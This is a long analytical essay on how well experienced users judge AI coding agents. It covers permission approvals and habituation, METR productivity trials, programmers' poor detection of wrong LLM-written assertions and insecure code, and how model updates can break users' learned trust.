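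Users seem to time some of their interruptions well. Baumann and colleagues found that nearly 15% of interruptions came when the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although this step accounts for only 0.1% of the agent's actions. Some of these users may have been rejecting the plan when the agent presented it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a specific action. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 programmers, most with long experience, found that 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones.

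Concentrating on plans makes sense because correcting one can prevent hours of wasted work. But a user who rejects a plan hasn't always caught a mistake, and may just prefer another approach. The agent may also carry out a good plan badly.

### Experience, or something that comes with it?

Anthropic compared users with different numbers of sessions, so the experienced users may have differed from the others from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

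Suppose 20 of every 100 new users auto-approve everything from their first day, and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, auto-approval will rise from 20% to 40% of sessions without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic could test this by checking how often the users who reached 750 sessions auto-approved in their first 50.

Settings are another possible cause. Beginners approved each action partly because that was Claude Code's default, and some may have wanted auto-approval before they knew it existed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission requests. In Anthropic's averages, a person who changes a setting once and forgets about it looks much the same as someone whose trust grows with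 every session, but their individual histories would differ. Someone who turns auto-approval on for tests and off for migrations is probably judging when to trust Claude, while someone who turns it on once and leaves it on may not be.

If the switch to auto-approval explained the whole rise in interruptions, its effect would have to be very large. Let *a* be the share of turns that users interrupt when they auto-approve, and *m* the share when they don't. If all sessions have the same number of turns, then

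0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% for beginners, and

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9% for experienced users.

This gives *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. It would be surprising if people interrupted 21 times as often under auto-approval, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic could check by comparing the two kinds of session directly.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which makes another test possible. If people who joined after that date interrupt Claude in about 9% of turns from the start, the old default probably mattered more than experience. The comparison would be imperfect because the new default isn't full auto-approval and the models have also changed.

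Harder tasks may be the most serious rival explanation because they could account for both changes. A long job involves too many steps to approve one by one, and more can go wrong. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude more on complex tasks. It also estimated that, for agents other companies had built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

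The quality of the agent's work also matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much tasks and circumstances could matter. It rates users in about 400,000 sessions by how much they seem to know about the task, rather than by their experience with the agent. A prompt from a novice typically set off about 5 actions, and one from an expert about 12, or 140% more. After allowing for the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, each step up the five-point scale added only 9% more actions, or about 41% over four steps.

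If tasks and circumstances explain so much of how much experts let Claude do on its own, they might also explain much of the rise in auto-approval. To find out, researchers would need to compare beginners and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty. The expertise ratings can't show whether experts check more carefully, because the ratings are partly based on what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it.

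### When approval becomes a habit

Users may also approve more because they have stopped paying attention. The earlier research on complacency gives good reason to expect this kind of *habituation*, which means responding less to something because it keeps happening. Habituation would explain why auto-approval rises with experience, but not why interruptions also rise. Still, someone could approve every request without reading it and interrupt only when something on the screen looked wrong.

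Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

Being busy has a similar effect. Another interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". This person's log would contain only approvals, but the reason would be the deadline rather than trust or habit.

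Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same people over time, which makes selection a smaller problem. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least 10 code changes written by agents for open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth.

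In the same projects, approval of agents' changes rose between January and June, while approval of changes written by people fell from 38% to 29%, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. The agents' changes also stayed about the same size, so the rise wasn't simply due to reviewers getting smaller changes.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, partly because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. They argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. But under the checking rule described earlier, someone who learns that an agent makes fewer mistakes should check it less.

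Comments are also a poor measure of attention, since reviewers mostly comment when they find something to say. If good changes get no comments and bad ones get two each, a fall in the share of bad changes from 50% to 40% would reduce comments from 1.0 to 0.8 per review, almost exactly as in the study. Approvals would also rise, even though everyone was reading as carefully as before.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. Later bug reports could help show whether reviewers approved more changes because the code had improved or because they had stopped checking it. If better code led to the extra approvals, the share of approved changes that later needed fixing should have stayed the same or fallen. If reviewers had stopped checking, that share should have risen, unless the code had improved enough to offset the lack of checking.

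More direct evidence comes from a test conducted for Anthropic, in which paid testers missed most of an agent's dangerous requests, and missed more as sessions got longer. But they weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad approval and knew less about what was normal for the project.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests in their real work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many are clicking through by reflex. Researchers can't tell from the approval rate whether people are paying attention unless they also know which requests were dangerous. Most requests are probably harmless, and if only one in 200 deserved a refusal, a perfect user would approve 99.5%.

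The best test would occasionally insert harmless requests that look harmful into experienced users' own projects. Researchers would count how many of these and how many ordinary requests the users refused. Users who had learned what to worry about would refuse fewer ordinary requests than beginners but still refuse the harmful-looking ones. Habituated users would approve more of both.

### Is the checking fitted to the task?

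Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still be careless about its actions. Respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* had used agents for a median of 12 months, and 105 of them said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these 105, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

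Reading the finished code won't always reveal what the agent did while writing it. For example, the agent may have deleted data or read a password. But approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible, especially if the agent is working in an isolated test environment. The survey measured what people usually do, not whether their approvals were mistakes.

Developers were asked about seven kinds of action. The share who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside services. If developers' habits with each kind of action were independent, at least 81% of those who faced all seven would often approve at least one kind without close review. The actual figure was 64%. So the habit seems concentrated in certain developers, who approve several kinds of action without much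 thought, while others look closely at all of them.

The developers also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Because these percentages describe squared differences, the typical gap between two developers was about 3.6 times the typical gap between two activities. High autonomy (4 or 5) was more common in testing (53% of developers) than in planning (34%), but in each activity some developers chose 1 and others chose 5.

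In the survey, a developer who gave an agent a lot of freedom with tests was also likely to give it more freedom than the average developer did with security work. That looks more like a general attitude to agents than detailed knowledge of where they fail, and it counts against the idea that users fit their trust closely to the task. If agents are generally better at some activities than others, and users have learned which, then most users should loosen and tighten their control on the same activities. The average ratings for different activities would then be far apart, and ratings would depend less on which developer was answering.

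The result doesn't rule out that individual developers adjust their trust to the activity in their own ways. Developers' overall levels and the averages for activities leave 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is noise, but some may reflect what developers know about their own projects. One developer might trust an agent with tests but not documentation, another might do the reverse, and both could be right. The activities are also broad, and testing, debugging and planning all include some of the small, well-defined jobs that developers like to delegate.

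Large differences between developers can be reasonable too, since their projects carry different risks. Many agents also apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, so developers might find it too much trouble to treat each activity differently, even if they wanted to.

Users say they adjust their checking to the kind of action. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. Developers can check this way without knowing anything about a particular agent's weaknesses, because they are judging how much damage an action could do and whether it suits the job.

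*From Delegation to Action Approval* found little sign that developers who gave agents more freedom took more care in other ways. They tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

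These developers may have been watching the agent and interrupting it instead, as Anthropic suggests experienced users do. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The researchers propose testing whether those respondents review permission requests less closely, but haven't done so yet.

To find out whether the unexplained 70.3% contains real knowledge, researchers could ask the same developers for their ratings again a month later. A stable personal pattern would show up both times, unlike noise. The researchers could then compare each developer's pattern with how often the agent had failed at each activity in that developer's project. A developer who repeatedly gave the agent less freedom on the activities where it failed more often would have good resolution, even if nobody else's ratings looked the same.

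## How accurate are experienced users' judgements?

A developer can be right about how much time an agent saves her overall but wrong about which tasks it helps with. Suppose that each month she has her agent write ten sets of tests and ten migrations. It saves her 40 minutes on each set of tests but adds 30 minutes to each migration, so it saves an average of 5 minutes per job. If she believes it saves about 5 minutes on every job, she is right about the average but wrong about both kinds of task, and she could save four times as much time by writing the migrations herself. Even if she knew how the agent affected her time on each kind of task, she might not be able to tell whether a particular migration is correct.

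An experienced user may learn later whether a migration worked, but she never learns how long the job would have taken without an AI agent, because she does each job only once.

### Does the assistant save time overall?

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

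Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The slowdown is out of date, since current models are far better than the ones tested. The misjudgement may last longer, but most of these developers weren't heavy users of the tool they were judging. Although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR gave them basic training in it. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who already knew Cursor, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But the study had so few developers that it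 could easily have missed an improvement, and a heavy user would pass 50 hours within weeks. These comparisons also don't show whether the practised developers were better at judging their own speed, only how fast they worked.

One possible explanation for the mistake is that users never see how long the same job would have taken without AI. A developer who finishes a job in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken her alone, and she may guess three. But *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of much smaller tasks, points to a different mistake. One sample of American adults predicted how long it would take to do things like add two numbers, find a spelling error or write a thank-you note. Another sample, which included some of the same people, did the tasks.

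| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With a chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well, but they expected the chatbot to take half as long as it did. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. Anyone could find this out by timing themselves, without having to imagine how the task would have gone otherwise.

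A little practice with the chatbot didn't improve people's judgement. In another of the experiments, some people first did two tasks with AI and others did two alone. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People gave this rating after making their choices, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Two tasks also tell us little about people who have used a chatbot much more.

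### Why later trials are harder to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). For the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on task time.

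METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to take part.

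Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. It saves her 20% overall. If she keeps three of the four out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks will show a saving of only 7%.

It has also become harder to measure how long tasks take. A developer who works on one task while an agent works on another can't easily say how long either took. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much.

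One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The refusals don't prove that the benefit is large, because most developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down. Some of them said the work took less effort with AI, which is a good reason to want it and could also make the work seem faster than it is.

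In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months and coding agents for an average of 7. It asked about *speed*, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and *value*, meaning how much more useful work people produced. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days gains a lot of speed, but perhaps little value if she wouldn't have built it otherwise. The median respondent reported three times the speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

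In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. They may have learned to get more out of the tools, but people who gain more also have more reason to keep using them. Experienced users may also overestimate their gains more than others do. METR didn't measure respondents' actual gains, so the results are consistent with all three explanations.

Some answers appear to be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made them more realistic, but METR acknowledges that they may have overcorrected or may do work that AI helps with less.

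Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first trial was under way then, and AI was slowing its participants down. Both results could be true, because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who had good experiences with AI may have been more likely to reply.

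A newer design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on November 30, randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured the speedup from one model over another, but not the speedup over working without AI, which users in the earlier trials had misjudged.

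### Do users know which tasks it helps with?

Developers in the first trial were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have done those without it, and being allowed to use AI should hardly have slowed them down. But screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of the tasks where they could. The 19% slowdown is therefore evidence that they chose badly, unless they knowingly accepted slower work because it took less effort. Some said they had used AI more than usual because of the trial, but they were slowed down about as much as the others.

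The correlation between the developers' forecasts and the time tasks actually took shows that they knew which tasks were long, but not that they could judge how much time AI would save. It was 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. A developer who assumed that AI would take a quarter off every task would get the same correlation as one who forecast the times without AI, because multiplying all the forecasts by the same number doesn't change their order or relative spacing.

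A reanalysis of data from METR's second trial tested whether developers know where AI helps by comparing tasks on which they expected a large time saving with the rest. AI shortened the work by an estimated 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before tasks were randomly assigned, would take at least an hour less with AI. The estimate was 5% for the other tasks and 6% overall.

One would expect this if developers had some idea of where AI helps, but the evidence is weak. Going by METR's intervals, the overall estimate of 6% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The gap between two groups of tasks is at least twice as uncertain, because each group contains only some of the data, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The one-hour cutoff was also chosen after some experimentation. The raw difference between the two forecasts had given odd results, and higher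 cutoffs tended to make the gap look bigger.

The cutoff also mixes the expected benefit of AI with the length of the task. A four-hour job that a developer expects to finish in three hours with AI counts as a large saving, but a 50-minute job that she expects to finish in five minutes doesn't. If AI helps more with long jobs, the result would look the same even if developers couldn't predict which long jobs it would help with.

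However, the trial may understate how much developers know, because they left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. If they were right about those tasks, the true gap is wider than 7 points.

Even if the developers ranked the tasks roughly correctly, they probably overestimated the savings. An hour is more than 12% of any task shorter than 8 hours and 20 minutes, so unless most tasks in the high-saving group were longer than that, developers saved less on them than they had predicted. The reanalysis also suggests that the benefit varied between developers and that AI shortened tasks by about 25% for the one who gained most. A claim that would be far too optimistic for the average developer could therefore be accurate for that person.

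Claude users seem to match the model to the task, at least roughly. According to Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026), people with paid accounts used Opus, the most capable kind of model on offer, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. They also used it more for better-paid work. This may be partly because they sense which tasks a weaker model would get wrong. But Opus also uses up a subscriber's allowance faster, and students may be more careful with theirs.

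### Do people get better results with experience?

In the same Anthropic report, which covers a week in February 2026, experienced users are those who had signed up at least six months earlier. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users.

Experienced users might bring easier requests, so Anthropic also compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as analysing the finances of particular companies. The difference shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also allowed for the model, the country, the type of use and other factors.

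These controls help to rule out some explanations, but comparing people on the same task also leaves out the skill of choosing what to delegate. A user who has learned to give Claude only the jobs it does well will have more success because of the tasks she brings. Some of the drop from 5 points to 3 could therefore reflect this skill, though it could equally reflect differences in what people's jobs require.

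Defining experienced users as those who signed up at least six months ago also ignores how much they have used AI. Someone who opened an account a year ago and has used it three times counts as experienced, while someone who switched to Claude last week after two years of daily work with ChatGPT counts as new. These misclassifications would make the effect of experience look smaller than it is.

Other differences between the groups could make the effect look bigger. People who signed up early may have been more technical from the start. Anthropic found that users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each year since they had joined. Comparing early and newer users on the same financial analysis doesn't remove these differences.

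People who quit are also missing, as they were from the surveys of trust. Suppose that, of 100 new users, half succeed with 80% of their requests and half with 60%, for an average of 70%. If 5 of the first half and 30 of the second half give up within six months, those who stay will average nearly 74%. That gap of about 4 points matches the one in Anthropic's data, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and says that over time it will be better able to separate them from learning.

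Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It could read what the user and the assistant wrote, but it couldn't see whether the spreadsheet balanced or the code kept working once in use. If a user accepts a made-up figure and thanks the assistant for it, the conversation may well look like a success. Experienced users may also state more clearly what they want, which would make it easier for Claude to recognize that they got it. The measure is least reliable for mistakes that users miss, though neither problem means that the 4 points are wrong.

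People who had used Claude longer were also more likely to work through several rounds with it, and less likely to hand over a whole task and take the result. Experienced users of Claude Code, however, more often let it act without asking them first. The two findings concern different products and needn't conflict, since someone can let an agent run freely and still send its work back several times. Going back and forth may be how experienced users catch mistakes, or they may just have harder problems that take more rounds.

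### Can users tell whether a particular answer is right?

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 programmers a series of short functions. Each function came with an *assertion*, a line of code stating something that should always be true of the function's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or not.

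In the hardest case, the function returned the items that two lists have in common, with each item appearing once. The wrong assertion looked reasonable but didn't allow for an item that appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed that it was wrong.

Most assistants are right more than half the time. If 90 of 100 assertions were correct, the programmers would, at these rates, accept about 67 correct and 5 incorrect ones, and reject about 23 correct and 5 incorrect ones. Checking would raise the share of correct assertions among those they accepted from 90% to only about 93%, and more than four in five of their rejections would be mistakes. They spent a little over two minutes on each assertion and caught about half the errors, close to what an earlier example assumed for a 2-minute check. But that example left out false alarms, which would have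 taken them more time.

Neither programming experience nor how much people used language models predicted how accurate they were. This isn't strong evidence about heavy users, because a study of 86 people could have missed a moderate advantage. The assertions also came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concerned small functions that the programmers had no part in writing. Heavy users' knowledge is mostly about their own agents and projects, and they had no chance to use that knowledge here.

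In a smaller follow-up that is more relevant to tacit knowledge, ten other programmers talked through their reasoning while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since people may fall back on it when a problem is too hard to reason through. But few of these programmers had much practice at this kind of judgement, and Kahneman and Klein's work gives no reason to trust intuition in those conditions. Intuition about a familiar agent's migrations, formed over months of seeing them succeed or fail, could be much more accurate.

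Explanations can make users' confidence even less informative. Programmers were more confident when a comment described only part of what the assertion did than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99). They were also less accurate with the partial comment than with a complete one. Agents usually explain their work, so a user may feel most confident in an answer when the explanation leaves out the difficult part.

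Being suspicious of AI in general does not solve the problem either. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, about 65% of reviewers said they initially trusted a code change less if AI had written it, and neither programming nor reviewing experience predicted the size of the drop. A reviewer who lowers her trust in every AI-written change will reject more good changes as well as more bad ones.

### Security mistakes

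Experience should help least with security, where feedback on mistakes is so slow.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote code for two security tasks, one on encrypted connections in Java and the other on OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another. Only some had an AI assistant. Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, but most thought they had, even though they knew the researchers would assess security.

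Three people without AI and one with it recognized that their code was insecure on the Java task, as did five without AI and two with it on the OAuth task. This fits the earlier finding that programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code and felt more sure of it, but the numbers are tiny. It is clearer that people judged the security of their code badly with or without AI. Less experienced programmers judged it somewhat worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

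In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 professional engineers about security, then watched them use an AI coding tool. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been talking about it. Only two caught a security flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. One, with about a year and a half of professional experience, saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it named a kind of attack he hadn't thought of.

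The two who succeeded came from different experience groups, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience didn't reliably predict who would do well. With only two successes, though, hardly any pattern could have shown up. The groups also reflect whether people started their careers before or after AI tools became common, rather than how long they had used the tools. An engineer in the "Pre-AI" group might have used an assistant every day for three years.

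Participants' comments about the work are more useful. Several were satisfied with insecure code, and Bappy and colleagues report that participants trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. They were poor at making a distinction that matters a great deal. However, one engineer who was happy with the result said he wouldn't be happy with it "in actual job life". People may check more carefully when their own systems are at risk, so a short exercise could make their judgement look worse than it is at work.

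### Does heavy use make people overconfident?

Overconfidence seems to grow as problems get harder. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), the share of ChatGPT users who thought they had the right answer exceeded the share of correct answers by 9.5 percentage points on the first problem, 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. The share of correct answers includes everyone who attempted the problem, not only ChatGPT users, so these gaps overstate ChatGPT users' overconfidence if they did better than the rest. ChatGPT users also seem to have had some sense of their limits, since 86% thought they could verify the answer to a simple problem and only 59% thought so for a complex one.

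*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) comes closest to testing heavy use directly, though it used an unusual task in which people judged whether videos were AI-generated. Those who used generative AI more were better at the task but overestimated their accuracy by more. To illustrate with made-up figures, light users might get 60% right and think they got 65%, while heavy users get 65% right and think they got 75%. The link with use was modest. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were even more overconfident.

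If the same thing happens with assistants, a heavy user could be better than a beginner at spotting bad answers and still check too few answers, because her confidence has grown faster than her skill. But recognizing a fake video isn't much like knowing when an agent will fail at a migration. Developers also find out when their code crashes, while people who watch videos online rarely learn whether they guessed right.

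No published study appears to have followed heavy users of AI assistants for months and compared their confidence in individual answers with whether those answers were right. Most existing experiments last about an hour and use unfamiliar problems, so they are suited to testing general skill. It is unclear whether a developer who has worked with one agent on one codebase for a year knows quite precisely which of its answers to doubt or only feels that she does.

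## What happens when an update changes where the assistant fails?

When an agent's model is updated, a developer who knew exactly which of its answers to doubt may no longer know. The new version may be better on average but fail at something she has learned not to check. She and the agent could then do worse work together than before, even though the agent alone does better.

Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital, so she can enrol them in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases an update that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may act on them.

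Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, and the old version makes 50 mistakes, all about younger patients, while the new version makes 20, all about elderly ones. If she checks every younger patient's case herself and catches every mistake there, the old version's mistakes don't affect her decisions, but all 20 of the new version's do.

### Compatible and incompatible updates

Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user if it brings no new errors where that user trusts the system. As before, let *m*(*x*) mean that the user trusts the AI on input *x*. Let *A*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) mean that version *h* gives the right answer to *x*. An update from *h*₁ to *h*₂ is locally compatible if, for every *x*,

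*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

In other words, the new version must be right wherever the old version was right and the user trusts the AI. Any update passes this test if the user never trusts the AI, but the doctor's update fails it on 20 patients.

An update is *globally compatible* if it brings no new errors, a condition that drops *m*(*x*). Such an update is also locally compatible with every user, whatever they trust. Global compatibility is the more practical goal for a developer with many users, who can't easily find out what each of them trusts, but few updates will achieve it completely. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes, as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

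Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 tasks right before an update and 85 right after it, but 12 of the tasks it now gets wrong are ones it used to get right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Of the 80 tasks the old version got right, the new version gets 68 right, so the score is 68 / 80 = 0.85. A user who skips checking those 80 tasks now misses 12 errors, where before they missed none. The new version also gets 17 of the other 20 tasks right (85%), so knowing where the old version failed doesn't help predict where the new one will.

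The table below shows how much time different users lose per 100 tasks. As in earlier examples, we assume that a check takes 2 minutes and catches every error, and that a missed error loses 20 minutes.

| What the user checks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 tasks the old version got wrong | 40 min | 280 min |
| Everything | 200 min | 200 min |
| Nothing | 400 min | 300 min |

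The update saves time for the user who never checks anything, but it hurts the user who knew the old version perfectly more than anyone else. She would now do better to ignore what she learned about the old version and check everything.

Her first impression of the update may also mislead her. The old version failed on all 20 of the tasks she still checks, and the new one succeeds on 17 of them. Unless she learns of some of the new errors in another way, she will see only evidence that the assistant has improved. If she then trusts it more in general, she will have even less reason to check the 80 tasks that contain the 12 new errors.

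An update with a high compatibility score can still do harm. In the doctor's case, the new version gets right 930 of the 950 predictions that the old version got right, for a score of 0.98, but she catches none of its mistakes. An update with a low score can also be harmless for a particular user. If the 12 new errors in the other example were all in database migrations, a developer who reads every migration would catch them.

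### The assembly-line experiment

Bansal and colleagues used the Marvin game, set on an imaginary assembly line, to test the effect of updates. Players decide whether each object is defective, either by accepting Marvin's recommendation or by pressing a "compute" button that always finds the right answer. As before, players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

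Each game had 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin, which had been right 80% of the time, with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of players, the update left the rule for Marvin's errors unchanged. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, with a new error rule that included some objects Marvin had previously got right.

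The compatible update raised players' scores. Players who got the incompatible update had to learn a new rule, so they did worse than those whose Marvin stayed 80% accurate throughout. Their scores dropped after the update and then levelled off again.

The payments made this result likely. A player who knew the error rule perfectly would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the better Marvin could earn the player at most 15 cents more over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong recommendation cost 16 cents, so a player who had mastered the old rule and needed even one mistake to discover the new one would lose more than the update could add. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. If it had been 4 cents, such a player could have made three mistakes and still gained from the update.

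The researchers designed the incompatible update to disrupt players, so they also tested whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained one version of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They did this with both logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. The table gives each classifier's *AUC*. When predicting reoffending, for example, AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't.

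| What the classifier predicts | Logistic regression: AUC | Score | Neural network: AUC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Whether a hospital patient will die | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

All the classifiers improved, but none of the updates came close to a score of 1. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the work, concludes that current learning algorithms don't produce compatible updates and proposes penalizing new errors during training.

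The lowest score, 0.40, is hard to interpret. It means that the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. If the old version had been right 70% of the time, the new one could be right at most 58% of the time, even if it corrected all the old errors. A classifier can have a higher AUC and still label fewer cases correctly, because AUC measures how well it ranks cases, but few people would call that an improvement. Bansal and colleagues also say a score of zero means that all the errors are new, which doesn't follow from their formula. If all 15 errors in the 100-task example were new, the score would be 65 / 80, or 0.81. The comparison is also unusually harsh, since a classifier trained on only 200 examples depends heavily on which 200 it gets. The scores are good evidence that retraining can introduce many new errors, but weaker evidence of how many a typical update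 introduces.

### Beyond the game

The players were crowd workers who had never used Marvin before the game, and 75 rounds is short compared with a year of daily use. They also had a simple rule to learn and saw the result of each decision immediately. A developer whose agent starts writing bad tests may not find out for months if she doesn't read them. So the experiment could understate how long the disruption lasts for heavy users.

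It could also overstate the disruption. The players had learned a clear rule, while most users of language models have only a rough idea of where their assistant fails, so an update invalidates less of what they know. A new model may also improve by much more than 5 points. And if a user never checks tasks that the old version gets right 95% of the time, and the new version gets 99% of them right, she will miss fewer errors even if all the remaining ones are new.

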